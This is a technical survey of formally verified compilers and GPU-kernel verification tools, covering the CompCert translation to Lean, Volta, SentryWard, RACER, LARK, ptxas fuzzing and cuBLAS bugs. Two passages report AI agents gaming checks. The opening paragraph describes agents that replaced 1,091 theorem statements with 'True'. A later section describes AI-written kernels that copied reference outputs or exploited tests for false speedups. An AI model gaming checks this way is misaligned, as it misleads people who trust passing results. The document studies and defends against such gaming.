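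The agents translated definitions and theorem statements first and left most of the proofs for later. The first audit found that they had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True". Lean accepts a proof of "True" immediately, so the project compiled without errors. Other agents compared the translation with the original over 11 broad rounds of review. Reviewing and repairing the definitions used about 59% of the recorded tokens, more than twice as many as the main proof-writing stage.

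The reviews missed a few errors. In one case, a theorem about floating-point numbers lacked two assumptions about the number format. An agent trying to prove the theorem found a counterexample, which exposed the error.

There is no proof that the Lean version is equivalent to the Rocq original, so Wang and colleagues compiled more than 18,000 programs with both compilers, compared an intermediate representation at nine stages, and found it identical every time. This is strong evidence that the agents translated the compiler correctly, but it doesn't test the definitions of C and assembly on which the final theorem depends. The evidence for those definitions comes from the agents' reviews.

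| | First verified CompCert | Axon | CompCert4Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | New compiler for C | New compiler for a small language | CompCert 3.17 and its proofs |
| Effort | About three person-years | 34 days with one supervisor | About six weeks with one expert |
| Size | 42,000 lines of Rocq | 38,188 lines of Lean | 391,963 lines of Lean for the core |
| Output | Assembly | ARM assembly | x86-64 assembly |

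The line counts aren't directly comparable, because the figure for CompCert4Lean includes comments and blank lines but Axon's doesn't. The AI projects also had easier starting points. Axon's language has no procedures and only one-dimensional arrays, and its agent had almost certainly seen earlier verified compilers in training. The agents behind CompCert4Lean could consult a finished proof.

Agents can also extend a verified compiler. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6-astra 24 hours to make the programs compiled by CompCert4Lean run faster. It added three optimisation passes, with proofs, and the programs ran 11.7% faster than with the original CompCert. In the Rocq version, the same model added no passes and achieved a 2.3% speedup. The model had only one attempt in each language, so the difference may partly be due to chance.

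Writing proofs is therefore no longer the main obstacle to verifying a compiler. Someone still has to make sure that the theorem statements, the language definitions and the model of the machine are right. Lean can't do this, and both projects made mistakes in these parts that their proofs did not reveal.

### From verified loops to GPU code

No compiler in this section produces verified GPU code. ATL's loops run one after another, whereas a GPU kernel runs thousands of threads that share memory, so a proof must also rule out conflicts between them. As a step towards verified GPU code, Liu has formalised part of CuTe, a system NVIDIA uses to describe how tensors are laid out in memory and divided among threads. Those proofs cover the layouts but not the machine code that NVIDIA's tools generate.

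Combining the existing theorems would not be straightforward either, even for CPUs. CompCert could in principle compile the C code from ATL, but the two proofs would not yet form a chain from tensor program to assembly, because ATL's theorem treats the numbers in the C program as reals and CompCert's treats them as floats. To connect them, someone would have to give ATL a floating-point semantics or prove a bound on the rounding error. ATL's core language also has no exponential function, so it can't yet express the softmax example.

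Production compilers choose their optimisations automatically, while an ATL user has to select each rewrite. For a compiler such as XLA, checking each output is the more realistic option, and the MLIR validators already do this for some steps. Extending their checks to NVIDIA GPUs would require a formal semantics for PTX or SASS.

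## Verifying GPU kernels down to the last documented instruction set

Researchers who want to verify a GPU kernel as close to the hardware as possible usually work with PTX, the lowest level of NVIDIA's stack with a public specification. Most kernel languages compile to PTX, so one checker can handle kernels written by people, compilers and AI models.

### Threads, barriers and data races

Every thread of a GPU kernel runs the same function and uses its own index to select its data. The GPU groups threads into warps of 32, and several warps form a thread block, which typically has 128 to 1,024 threads. Each thread has private registers. The threads of a block have a small, fast shared memory on the chip, and all blocks can access the GPU's large global memory.

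Threads can run at different speeds, so they need barriers to exchange data safely. A barrier is a point in the code where each thread waits until all threads in the block have arrived. A typical kernel copies a tile of a matrix into shared memory, waits at a barrier, computes with the tile, and waits at another barrier before overwriting it.

Leaving out a barrier can cause a data race. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) defines a race as two threads accessing the same memory location, at least one of them writing, with no synchronisation to order the accesses. The paper is a retrospective on GPUVerify, a tool from Imperial College London and Microsoft Research designed to prove kernels free of races. Its developers chose this narrow goal so that the tool could be highly automatic. But a kernel without races may still compute the wrong function, so most newer tools check for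 both races and functional correctness.

Tests are a poor way to find races because a race's outcome depends on timing. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a matrix-product kernel of about 300 lines in which one warp repeatedly loads part of each matrix into shared memory and multiplies the parts. If the barrier before the next load is missing, one thread may overwrite numbers that another is still reading. On a particular GPU the warp may always finish reading in time, so the kernel passes every test, but PTX doesn't guarantee that order.

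In *SentryWard*, Wu, Vennam and colleagues (2026) found an error of this type in FlashMLA, a library of attention kernels. The faulty kernel passed all 1,534 of its tests on an NVIDIA B200. When the researchers added a short delay before one of the reads, the kernel returned wrong outputs in 637 of the tests.

### Volta and the four-thread softmax

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents Volta, the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. Volta takes a simple reference kernel and an optimised one, both in PTX, and tries to prove that they return the same outputs for all inputs.

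Their main example is a softmax over four numbers, x₀ to x₃, with one thread for each. In the reference kernel, thread i does the following:

1. It writes exp(x_i) to position i of a shared array called buf.
2. It waits at a barrier.
3. It adds up all four entries of buf.
4. It divides exp(x_i) by the sum and stores the result.

The optimised kernel uses the method from FlashAttention, which needs no shared memory. Each thread reads the four inputs in turn and keeps a running maximum m and a running denominator d. When it reads a value v, it computes

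m′ = max(m, v)  and  d′ = d · exp(m − m′) + exp(v − m′).

At the end, thread i returns exp(x_i − m) / d.

Volta executes each kernel once, with symbols in place of the input numbers. It runs thread 0 up to the barrier, then thread 1, and so on, and opens the barrier when all four threads have arrived. For each memory location, it records which threads have accessed it since they last synchronised. If the reference kernel had no barrier, thread 0 would read buf[1] before thread 1 wrote to it, and Volta would report a race. If every unfinished thread is waiting at a barrier that can't open, Volta reports a deadlock.

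A real GPU could run the threads in many other orders. Volta doesn't have to try them because of a property called confluence. If a program in state s can reach state a under one schedule and state b under another, then both a and b can continue to some common state c:

s →* a and s →* b ⟹ there is a c with a →* c and b →* c.

By the confluence theorem, two schedules that both finish must end in the same state, because a finished program can't continue. Volta's rules also treat a race as a final state, so if the one schedule Volta runs ends normally, no other schedule can end in a race or a different output. The theorem covers only kernels in which the input values never affect which addresses a thread accesses or which barriers it reaches. Driscoll and colleagues verified the theorem in the proof assistant Agda and proved on paper that every race Volta reports can really occur.

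The symbolic runs produce a formula for each output. In the reference kernel, the denominator is e^x₀ + e^x₁ + e^x₂ + e^x₃. In the optimised one, with M₁, M₂ and M₃ as the successive maxima, it is

d = ((e^(x₀−M₁) + e^(x₁−M₁)) · e^(M₁−M₂) + e^(x₂−M₂)) · e^(M₂−M₃) + e^(x₃−M₃).

When Volta multiplies this out, M₁ and M₂ cancel and d becomes Σ_j e^(x_j−M₃). To compare the two fractions for output 0, it can then cross-multiply and subtract:

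e^x₀ · Σ_j e^(x_j−M₃) − e^(x₀−M₃) · Σ_j e^x_j = 0.

Each term e^(x₀+x_j−M₃) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two kernels agree.

In general, the procedure collects terms with the same exponent until the difference has the form

Σ_i p_i(x) · e^(h_i(x)),

where each p_i and h_i is a polynomial, the h_i are all different, and none has a constant term. Driscoll and colleagues prove that such a sum is zero for every x only if every p_i is zero. With a single variable, one can divide the sum by its fastest-growing exponential. As x increases, all the other terms shrink towards zero, so the polynomial left over must do so too, and only the zero polynomial does. The same argument then applies to the remaining terms. For several variables, they reduce the problem to one variable by choosing a random direction.

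The comparison needs no tolerance. If the optimised kernel had the padding bug from the 30-column softmax, a term 2e^(x_i−M) would remain in the difference, and Volta would reject the kernel even if the bug barely changed the output. The theorem doesn't cover the maximum function, which Volta handles with simplification rules that are enough for softmax. Z3 couldn't settle the formulas from any of the three ordinary FlashAttention kernels that Driscoll and colleagues tried.

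Volta finished every benchmark in under three minutes. The slowest, a FlashAttention kernel for one attention head with 512 keys, took about 163 seconds. Volta also verified a convolution that a language model had optimised over 13 rounds. It rejected three kernels from an NVIDIA tutorial on summing arrays because they relied on the threads of a warp running in lockstep, which NVIDIA no longer guarantees.

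These checks apply only when the number of threads, the tensor sizes, every memory address and the outcome of every branch are known in advance. Most matrix products and attention kernels qualify, but top-k doesn't, because it moves data according to the results of comparisons. Volta also compares only the first thread block of each kernel and assumes that the others behave alike. This is a significant gap because a bug at the edge of a matrix often affects only the last block, where the data doesn't fill a whole tile.

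### Bugs in production kernels

*RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) uses a similar method to search real libraries for bugs. It executes every thread of every block and can follow several kernel launches in sequence. To save time, it proves one output entry correct and reuses the proof for entries whose formulas differ only in which inputs they read.

RACER found 82 bugs in 2,408 kernels from 41 projects. Seventy-six of the bugs were new, and maintainers or independent contributors have confirmed 41 of those so far. Vu and Tan estimate that comparing outputs with a reference would reveal only 47 of the 82, even if a tester tried every possible input tensor.

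A normalisation kernel in the FlagGems library has a bug that a typical test would miss because the error is within the test's tolerance for rounding. The kernel stores r = 1/√(v + ε), where v is a variance and ε a small constant. It later recovers v as 1/r² + ε instead of 1/r² − ε, so the result is too large by 2ε. With v = 1 and ε = 10^−5, the result is 1.00002.

Other bugs affect memory that tests don't inspect. A kernel in the flash-linear-attention library computes 64 outputs correctly and then writes 4,032 more values past the end of the tensor. Another kernel adds its result to a memory cell that it never set to zero, and the test passes if the cell happens to contain zero.

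Volta detected nine of the 82 bugs, and NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer, which monitors a running kernel for memory errors and races, detected 18. The comparison favours RACER because Vu and Tan used only bugs that they had found with it, including six that they found by reading the code of kernels it couldn't decide.

### SentryWard and asynchronous kernels

The fastest kernels on recent NVIDIA GPUs don't fit Volta's model, because separate hardware units copy data and multiply matrices in the background. In a technique called warp specialisation, one warp (the producer) starts the copies and another (the consumer) starts the multiplications. A thread can move on to its next instruction before the copy it started has finished, so the order of instructions no longer determines when memory changes.

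These kernels synchronise through mbarriers, which have one counter for the arrivals still expected and another for the bytes still to be transferred. A round, or phase, ends when both reach zero. The byte counter goes down when a transfer completes and up when a thread announces a new one, so a phase can end too early.

In an example from Wu and colleagues, a producer loads two tiles of sizes a and b. It announces and starts the first transfer, then does the same for the second. The table shows the two counters, as (arrivals, bytes), for two possible schedules.

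| Step | First copy finishes early | First copy finishes late |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Announce tile A and arrive | (0, a) | (0, a) |
| Next event | Copy of A finishes: (0, 0) | Announce tile B: (0, a + b) |
| Effect | The phase ends without tile B | The phase ends after both copies |

With the schedule in the middle column, the consumer may multiply by a tile that hasn't arrived. Announcing both transfers together prevents the error.

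SentryWard, the tool that Wu and colleagues built for these kernels, simulates a kernel once and builds a graph showing which events must happen before others. It then checks whether a different schedule could assign any barrier update or wait to a different phase. For each phase, it checks whether any set of updates that could happen before the rest would bring both counters to zero. In the example, announcing tile A and finishing its copy form such a set. The number of sets can grow exponentially, but a minimum-cut algorithm finds the worst one without listing them all.

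If the kernel passes, this single happens-before graph describes the required order in every execution. SentryWard reports a race when two conflicting memory accesses have no path between them in the graph. It also checks that the kernel doesn't release memory that an operation is still using. If it finds neither error, each read returns the same value under every schedule, so SentryWard can write each output as a formula and compare it with a PyTorch reference.

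Wu and colleagues tested 189 configurations from 12 libraries and compilers. Each configuration is a kernel with fixed tensor shapes and launch settings.

| Result | Configurations |
|---|---|
| Verified | 105 |
| Flagged for a potential error | 64 |
| Unsupported | 17 |
| Not proved equivalent to the reference | 2 |
| Exceeded the analysis budget | 1 |

Successful verifications took a median of 14.9 seconds. All 17 unsupported configurations had control flow that SentryWard couldn't determine in advance, so the result doesn't show whether they are correct. The two failed equivalence proofs reflected real errors. Wu and colleagues inspected both kernels by hand and found permitted inputs for which the outputs differed from the reference.

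Some of the 64 flagged configurations share a bug; ten, for example, are variants of one FlashAttention kernel with the same fault. Of the 64, 33 had problems with the lifetime of memory or other resources, 18 had potential races, eight had barrier phases that could vary, and five had undefined behaviour. The findings led to fixes in CUTLASS (NVIDIA's open-source collection of kernel templates), FlashMLA, FlashInfer and vLLM.

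Some of these faults may never affect a running program. In a CUTLASS example, each thread signalled that it had finished with a block of memory before its background read was complete. The kernel worked only because the CUDA 13.2 compiler inserted the missing wait, which it wasn't required to do. Adding the wait to the source code therefore didn't change the machine code.

SentryWard can also speed up kernels by removing synchronisation that isn't needed for a given configuration. It did so in 83 of 95 kernels, which reduced running time by a median of 1% and at most 15%.

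The least realistic part of SentryWard's model is its assumption that every write is immediately visible to all threads, whereas a real GPU may delay this. SentryWard therefore doesn't check the fence instructions that programmers use to control such delays.

### A model of PTX in Lean

*Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) includes delayed writes and allows branches that depend on data. The tradeoff is that each kernel needs its own proof, usually written by an AI model.

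Koska and colleagues start from NVIDIA's memory model for PTX, a set of rules about which writes a read may return. These rules apply to a completed list of memory events and don't describe how a program produces that list. To model this, they give each thread an oracle, an arbitrary sequence of values o(0), o(1), o(2) and so on. Whenever the thread needs a value from outside, such as the result of a load from memory, it takes the next one in the sequence. The oracle therefore determines the thread's path through the program, including its branches and loops. The model then discards every combination of paths in which the oracles' values break the memory rules.

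Suppose a memory cell x contains 0. Thread 0 writes 1 to x, both threads wait at a barrier, and thread 1 reads x. At first, thread 1's oracle may return any number.

- If it returns 57, the model discards the execution, because x never held 57.
- If it returns 0, the causality axiom rules it out. The barrier places the write before the read, so the read can't return the older value.
- Only 1 remains.

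A correctness theorem in this model guarantees that, for every launch that meets the stated conditions, every execution that obeys the rules and finishes leaves the specified result in memory. Koska and colleagues also prove that at least one such execution exists. Without that proof, the rules might contradict each other and allow no executions, which would make the theorem true of any kernel.

The proof leaves out two of NVIDIA's axioms, one of which forbids certain circular executions in which values appear "out of thin air". With fewer axioms, the theorem must hold for more executions, so the omission doesn't weaken it.

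One of their kernels demonstrates a capability of the model that Volta and SentryWard lack. Two thread blocks each add 1 to a shared counter and receive its previous value. The block that receives 0 does one job, and the block that receives 1 does the other. Nobody can predict which block will do which job. The proof uses the rules for atomic operations to show that the blocks receive 0 and 1 in some order, so each job happens exactly once and the final memory is always the same.

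Koska and colleagues verified nine PTX programs totaling 454 instructions, including a FlashAttention kernel and a small mixture-of-experts layer. The proofs take up 34,034 lines, or about 75 per instruction. An 18-instruction elementwise kernel needed 1,077 lines, while a 98-instruction matrix product that overlaps copying with computation needed 16,973. AI models helped write the proofs, which Lean checked. The definitions that people have to review take up 2,629 lines.

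| | Volta | SentryWard | Lean model of PTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor shapes | Fixed | Fixed | Any that meet the stated conditions |
| Background copies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Branches that depend on data | No | No | Yes |
| Delayed writes | No | No | Yes |
| Work for a new kernel | Automatic, up to three minutes | Automatic, typically 15 seconds | A new proof, about 75 lines per instruction |

The Lean model is still far from handling production code. Koska and colleagues wrote all nine programs by hand and kept them simple, because compiled PTX contains optimisations that make proofs harder. The model supports 81 instruction forms but none of the matrix instructions specific to NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, and 121 of SentryWard's 189 configurations use those instructions. The theorems also don't show that a kernel ever finishes.

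### Checking kernels that AI models write

AI models can now write GPU kernels faster than experts can review them. Kernel-generation systems usually accept a kernel if it passes a set of tests, which the models sometimes exploit. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) describes kernels that copy the reference's output or omit necessary synchronisation to run faster. Zhang and colleagues report that some kernels on the KernelBench benchmark achieved false speedups of 50 to 120 times by exploiting the test program.

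ProofWright uses language models to write the proofs as well. An agent annotates the CUDA code so that VerCors, an existing verifier, can prove memory safety and rule out races. The annotations give each thread permissions for memory locations. Writing to a location requires a permission of 1, and reading requires any positive fraction. The permissions for a location cannot add up to more than 1, so while one thread can write to it, no other thread can read or write it. ProofWright verified these safety properties for 74% of the kernels in KernelBench's first level, taking about three minutes per kernel on average.

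It proved that the kernel computes the right function for only 14%, all of them simple operations that treat each entry separately. For these proofs, an agent describes the kernel's function in Rocq and proves that the description matches the PyTorch operation, for example by showing that (x + |x|)/2 equals max(0, x). The agent then turns the description into annotations, and VerCors checks the CUDA code against them. For now, a person has to confirm that the annotations match the description. If that person misses a mistake, VerCors may verify the kernel against the wrong specification.

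The safety proofs have a similar weakness, because ProofWright's agent chooses the conditions under which they apply. One kernel, a sigmoid written by GPT-4.1, processes numbers in groups of four and leaves any remainder to the first thread of a block. A mistake in the index lets several blocks process the same leftover numbers. The kernel passed its unit tests, and NVIDIA's race detector missed the error. In the code that Chatterjee and colleagues print, the blocks overlap only if each has one or two threads. The agent often assumes a fixed block size, such as 256 threads. This kernel would be safe under that condition, but the proof wouldn't cover launches with smaller blocks. Chatterjee and colleagues check that the conditions aren't trivially impossible to satisfy, but not that they are as general as possible.

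LARK, the system by Zhang and colleagues, doesn't let agents write the theorem. Fixed software translates the kernel into Lean and builds the statement from the task's PyTorch reference, its list of arguments and its launch settings. LARK then needs three proofs:

- Between barriers, no two threads access the same location if either of them writes to it.
- A version of the kernel that an agent has reorganised into loops and segments behaves exactly like the original.
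- The reorganised version computes the PyTorch function.

If an agent reorganises the kernel incorrectly, the second proof fails. GLM 5.3 completed the proofs for 10 of 12 single-operation kernels in PTX, and Opus 5.5 did so for all five fused kernels, including FlashAttention. Each fused kernel took an average of 107 million input tokens. Zhang and colleagues also made 42 altered versions of verified kernels, each with a single error, and LARK rejected all of them.

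LARK was then tried on ten production kernels, after small rewrites that in most cases also changed some details of what the kernels do. It verified nine. The tenth, a softmax from the llm.c library, has a race in which one thread reads an output cell while another may be writing to it. The program never uses the value it reads, so comparing outputs could not reveal the race. LARK rejects even harmless races like this one because its proof method requires a kernel to have no races.

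A wrong specification could still let a faulty kernel through. An AI agent writes the Lean version of each PyTorch reference, and Zhang and colleagues test this version but don't prove it correct. Their theorem also covers only the contents of the output tensors, and memory in their model has no limits, so a kernel could copy its inputs to another address and still receive a certificate. TrainVerify has the same gap. RACER's test for writes outside the declared tensors would detect such a copy.

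### What remains outside these proofs

Most of these tools treat floating-point numbers as real numbers, unlike the float-level proofs by Browne, Lee and Salvi. Driscoll and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a sound floating-point checker would reject many heavily optimised kernels. Because Volta treats floats as reals, it would accept a kernel with XLA's skipped conversions.

Because SentryWard's proofs are for fixed shapes, its result for a kernel doesn't cover a longer input or a different block size. To approve a program, an inspector would also have to list every configuration the program can launch and prevent it from launching others.

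A proof about PTX applies to the running program only if ptxas, which has had errors, translates the kernel correctly. Even a correct ptxas may not preserve what was proved if the PTX program contains undefined behaviour, such as a misaligned memory access. Koska and colleagues assume that it doesn't and explain why this is hard to prove. Suppose x and y both start at 0. Thread 0 reads x, does something undefined if the value is 1, and then writes 1 to y. Thread 1 copies y to x. If thread 0 runs its instructions in order, it can't reach the undefined step, because x becomes 1 only after thread 0 has read it. But a compiler may move the write to y ahead of the read of x. Thread 1 can then copy the 1 to x before thread 0 reads it, and thread 0 reaches the undefined step.

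Koska and colleagues have no precise account of which transformations of this kind ptxas may make. They suggest modelling the finished SASS instead, since it already includes the changes ptxas made, but NVIDIA hasn't fully documented SASS.

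## The closed assembler and kernel libraries

A PTX kernel has to pass through one more compiler, NVIDIA's closed-source ptxas, before an NVIDIA GPU can run it. NVIDIA calls ptxas an assembler, but it changes programs far more than a normal assembler, which replaces each line of text with the matching machine instruction. *PTXAS v13.0*, an unofficial analysis of a build from August 2025, counts 159 optimisation phases between the PTX text and the finished SASS.

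### From PTX to SASS

For each PTX operation, ptxas chooses machine instructions, a step called instruction selection. It also allocates registers. A PTX program can use any number of registers, but on the Turing architecture a thread has only 255 general-purpose registers, and any values that don't fit must go to slower memory. Finally, ptxas schedules the instructions by choosing their order and timing.

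An example from Wan and colleagues shows how selection and allocation interact. PTX has an instruction that computes d = a × b + c. On Turing, the corresponding machine instruction might be

`IMAD R0, R7, R0, R4`

which multiplies R7 by R0, adds R4 and stores the result in R0. Here a is in R7, b is in R0 and c is in R4, so the result overwrites b. This saves a register, and it is correct as long as the program doesn't need b again. If it does, a later instruction will read d instead. With a = 3, b = 5 and c = 2, that instruction would get 17 instead of 5, and the program would carry on running.

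Scheduling can be wrong even when every instruction is correct. Hayes, Hua and colleagues (2019) explain in *Decoding CUDA Binary* that since the Kepler generation the compiler, not the hardware, has decided how long an instruction must wait for earlier results, and has written these waiting times into the machine code. On Turing, each 128-bit instruction has 24 bits for such control information. If ptxas sets a wait too short, an instruction can read a register before the new value arrives.

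A proof about a PTX kernel doesn't mention SASS, so it provides no evidence that ptxas has avoided any of these errors.

### Two errors in NVIDIA's release notes

NVIDIA has documented some of its compiler's errors. For example, the *CUDA Toolkit 13.2 Update 2* release notes list a known issue affecting kernels that multiply matrices in the background.

In simplified form, such a kernel runs a loop that loads a block of numbers into register L, copies it to register C, and starts a multiplication that reads C. The loop then loads the next block into L without waiting for the multiplication to finish. This is safe because the load doesn't change C. But ptxas deleted the copy and made the multiplication read L directly. If L holds 7 in one round and 9 in the next, the first round's multiplication may use 9 instead of 7.

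Compilers often remove redundant copies, which is correct if each instruction finishes before the next one starts. Here, ptxas removed a copy that followed an instruction which waits for only part of the background work. The machine code has a race but the PTX kernel does not, so a checker such as SentryWard would be right to accept the PTX. NVIDIA suggested two workarounds and fixed the error in the next version, according to its *CUDA Toolkit 13.3* release notes.

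NVIDIA classed another error as critical. The threads of a warp normally execute the same instruction together. At an `if` statement, some threads may take the branch while others don't, and the compiler inserts instructions to bring them back together. When `if` statements were nested, the compiler sometimes left out these instructions for one level, and threads could continue with old or corrupted values in their registers. The fault had been present since CUDA 12.8. It was probably in ptxas, because the rejoining instructions belong to SASS and have no direct counterpart in PTX.

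The PTX text and the version of ptxas don't fully determine the SASS either. *PTXAS v13.0* counts 1,294 internal settings, which ptxas can read from environment variables or files. CUDA 13.3 also lets developers adjust compilation with encrypted control files, but NVIDIA doesn't guarantee correct compilation with these files. An inspector would have to record any such file along with the source code, but couldn't read the file's contents.

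### Fuzzing ptxas

*Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) describes an attempt to find errors in ptxas from outside. Lebar is a compiler engineer who has worked at Google, Waymo and OpenAI. In mid-May 2026, he had AI agents write a fuzzer that generates random PTX programs, compiles them with ptxas and checks whether the compiled programs behave as the originals specify.

He expected to find only a handful of bugs in a few weeks, because a closed compiler is harder to fuzz. Once a fuzzer finds a bug, it tends to keep finding new ways to trigger it. In an open-source compiler, the tester can fix the bug and carry on, but with ptxas the tester has to make the fuzzer avoid it. The tester also can't run a single optimisation pass on its own, or easily add code that shows which parts of the compiler a test has reached.

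Lebar had 40 miscompiled programs after three days and about 80 after another week. Some of them probably share a cause, so there are fewer separate faults. Many reduced to fairly ordinary instruction sequences. Lebar attributes the speed to better AI models. In January, he and an earlier model spent a few weeks fuzzing part of LLVM and found five bugs. This time, the agents picked the instructions, kept undefined behaviour out of the tests, shortened each failing program and adjusted the fuzzer after every bug, and Lebar never looked at the fuzzer's code.

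The test programs were random, so the count doesn't measure how often ptxas miscompiles real kernels. NVIDIA presumably tests real kernels more thoroughly than unusual combinations of instructions.

Lebar reported the bugs to NVIDIA, but his article of 28 May mentions no fixes from the company. NVIDIA's *CUDA Features Archive* (2026) dates CUDA 13.3 to 21 May, so the compiler fixes in that release were almost certainly too early to be a response. NVIDIA's later release notes for *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1* list one compiler fix, for instructions that send data between GPUs, and no known compiler issues. NVIDIA may have fixed some of Lebar's bugs in the versions between, and it doesn't necessarily list every fault it knows about. Lebar put his test programs on GitHub, so anyone with a suitable GPU can run them against a new version of ptxas, though only NVIDIA can look up why one fails.

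### What openness changed

Lebar ran the same kind of fuzzer on AMD's GPU compiler, which is open source and part of LLVM. He found bugs at roughly the same rate, so openness had not led to fewer bugs. AMD had already fixed five of them when the article appeared. Because the source was open, Lebar could read the fixes and apply them at once, and he could have fixed an urgent bug himself.

Users who find a bug in NVIDIA's compiler have to wait for a release that fixes it. In *Driver 591.44*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, users report programs that give wrong results when compiled from debug versions of their PTX. They upload the files and are promised a fix in a future driver. Later, one of them asks whether the 595 driver includes the fix, because the problem seems to have gone away.

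Because AMD's compiler is open source, Lebar could also have agents, 50 at a time, read its source code and look for mistakes, which isn't possible with ptxas. They reported one every four minutes, at a stage when the fuzzer needed hours to find anything new. On LLVM's compiler for ordinary x86 processors, they reported nearly two a minute. These reports were less reliable than the fuzzer's, because the agents relied on judgement and were sometimes wrong. Lebar had reviewed only about a fifth of the x86 reports.

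One report he did check described a serious bug in which LLVM could split an atomic store, a write that other threads must see all at once, into two separate writes. Another thread might then read a number that was half old and half new. Such errors depend on timing, so fuzzers rarely catch them. Reading the code cost more than $10,000 in a few hours, while a few days of fuzzing cost about $1,000. Lebar suspects that AI models may be able to find bugs in ptxas by reading its binary, but he had not tried it.

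LLVM's bug reports are also public, so anyone deciding whether to trust a version of LLVM can look them up. In January 2026, XChy reported a fuzzer-generated program that LLVM's PTX generator compiles incorrectly (*Wrong code at -Os on nvptx64-unknown-nvidiacl*).

### What a validator for ptxas would need

Outsiders can't prove ptxas correct without its source code, but translation validation needs only each kernel's PTX and SASS. The validator has to work out where the SASS program keeps each PTX value. In the multiply-add example, the correspondence changes as follows.

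| | R7 | R0 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the instruction | a | b | c |
| After the instruction | a | d | c |

The validator easily checks that R7 × R0 + R4 equals a × b + c, then records that no register still holds b. If the PTX program uses b later and the SASS hasn't saved a copy elsewhere, validation fails.

This reasoning depends on a formal semantics for SASS. Koska and colleagues have written one for part of PTX, but NVIDIA's public description of SASS gives little more than the name of each instruction and a short phrase such as "load from global memory". That is nearly enough to guess the rest for arithmetic instructions, but not enough to detect the errors above. To detect the deleted copy, the semantics would have to specify when a background multiplication reads its inputs. Detecting the failure to rejoin threads would require rules for how a warp splits and what happens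 to each thread's registers, and detecting a wait that is too short would require the delay of every instruction on that particular chip.

### How much of SASS outsiders have worked out

Hayes and colleagues worked out how NVIDIA encodes instructions as bits. NVIDIA supplies a disassembler, which turns machine code into readable SASS, but no assembler to do the reverse. Their software takes a known instruction, flips one bit at a time and runs the disassembler on each result. If flipping a bit changes R9 to R8 in the text, that bit belongs to the register number. With enough examples, the software can generate an assembler. The software worked on four generations of GPUs, from Fermi to Pascal.

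An encoding identifies certain bits as `IMAD R0, R7, R0, R4` but doesn't specify what the instruction computes. Wan and colleagues tried to recover the meanings of Turing's instructions. They based their guesses on the PTX manual, enthusiasts' articles, earlier research and an instruction list in the Nintendo Switch's developer documentation, and checked them in NVIDIA's debugger. To check the multiply-add, they paused the program just before the instruction, put known values in the three source registers, ran one step and looked at R0. If the inputs are 3, 5 and 2, for example, a result of 17 (3 × 5 + 2) confirms the guess for those values. The three inputs total 96 bits, too many to test every combination.

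Their tool, NVLift, translates SASS into LLVM's intermediate representation. It supports 47 of Turing's 163 instructions. These 47 make up 88.39% of the 90 million instructions that Wan and colleagues counted in 18 NVIDIA libraries, including cuBLAS and cuDNN. But NVLift may be able to translate a much smaller share of kernels completely, because a single unsupported instruction leaves a gap. None of the 47 is a matrix instruction for tensor cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic in AI workloads.

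Wan and colleagues wrote 11 kernels, including ReLU, convolution and max pooling, and NVLift translated all of them. They compiled the translations and compared their outputs with those of the original kernels. Five passed, and the other six stopped with illegal memory accesses, probably because NVLift had misread some addresses.

NVLift is intended for security analysis, where an approximate translation is useful. A validator for ptxas would need a more precise one. By design, NVLift drops the scheduling information and ignores the instructions that split and rejoin warps, so a validator based on it could not detect errors in either.

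Even NVIDIA's own tools can mishandle a documented PTX instruction. Compute Sanitizer, for example, reports out-of-bounds reads in correct cuBLAS kernels because it doesn't account for a copy instruction that reads fewer bytes than it writes and fills the rest with zeros.

*PTXAS v13.0* covers the compiler rather than the machine language. It analyses a decompiled 37.7-megabyte binary with about 40,000 functions and tries to identify what each part does. *Methodology*, a page of the same project, notes that the binary contains no debug symbols, so the names and purposes of functions are largely inferences. The analysis could help a tester target a particular optimisation phase, but it isn't a specification that a validator could use.

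### Why a new chip undoes much of this work

According to Hayes and colleagues, NVIDIA changes its machine language about once per generation. On Kepler chips, every eighth instruction slot held scheduling codes for the next seven instructions. Maxwell and Pascal used every fourth slot, and from Volta onwards each instruction has carried its own codes. Someone who had decoded Kepler's scheduling codes would have had to work them out again for Maxwell and again for Volta.

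Wan and colleagues are fairly optimistic about moving NVLift to other chips, because most instructions keep their core meaning. This is plausible for integer arithmetic and memory loads. Matrix instructions are harder because the background multiplications that ptxas mishandled are specific to Hopper, and Blackwell replaced them with a different set. *PTXAS v13.0* found 1,361 encoding routines in the tables for one Blackwell version.

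Older results become less useful as NVIDIA updates its hardware and software. Valpey and colleagues built their formal semantics for Pascal's SASS, and Hayes and colleagues' encodings also stop at Pascal, but NVIDIA's toolkit stopped compiling programs for Pascal in CUDA 13.0. CUDA 13.4 has preview support for Rubin, NVIDIA's next architecture. The addresses in *PTXAS v13.0* apply to a single build of ptxas, which NVIDIA has since replaced several times.

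### Matrix products from a closed library

When a tensor compiler uses a prewritten kernel, it inserts a call to cuBLAS for a matrix product, or to cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for operations such as convolution. The call passes the addresses of the tensors, their sizes and their number formats. For matrix products, the library has to compute

D = αAB + βC,

where α and β are numbers that the caller chooses.

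cuBLAS contains many kernels for computing this formula and picks among them at run time. `cublasLtMatmulAlgoGetHeuristic()` returns a list of candidates for the given sizes, formats and GPU, and the calling software runs one of them. A candidate's settings include how it divides the matrices into tiles and whether it splits the long sums. An inspector who knows that a program calls cuBLAS therefore doesn't know which code will run, and that code may change with the batch size.

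Tools such as TensorRight and TrainVerify define a matrix product by its formula and use that definition in their proofs. When the compiled program calls cuBLAS, their conclusions hold only if the library satisfies that formula for every permitted input. This is an axiom in the proofs, but NVIDIA's release notes contain several counterexamples.

| cuBLAS could return wrong results when | Present since | Fixed in |
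|---|---|---|
| It split long sums into unequal parts, under certain other conditions | CUDA 12.6 Update 2 | CUDA 13.4 Update 1 |
| A distance in memory, in bytes, didn't fit in a signed 32-bit integer | CUDA 12.6 Update 2 | CUDA 13.2 |
| Another kernel was using the GPU's tensor memory at the same time | cuBLAS 12.8 | CUDA 13.2 |
| A group of products included one whose sums had no terms | CUDA 13.1 | CUDA 13.2 |
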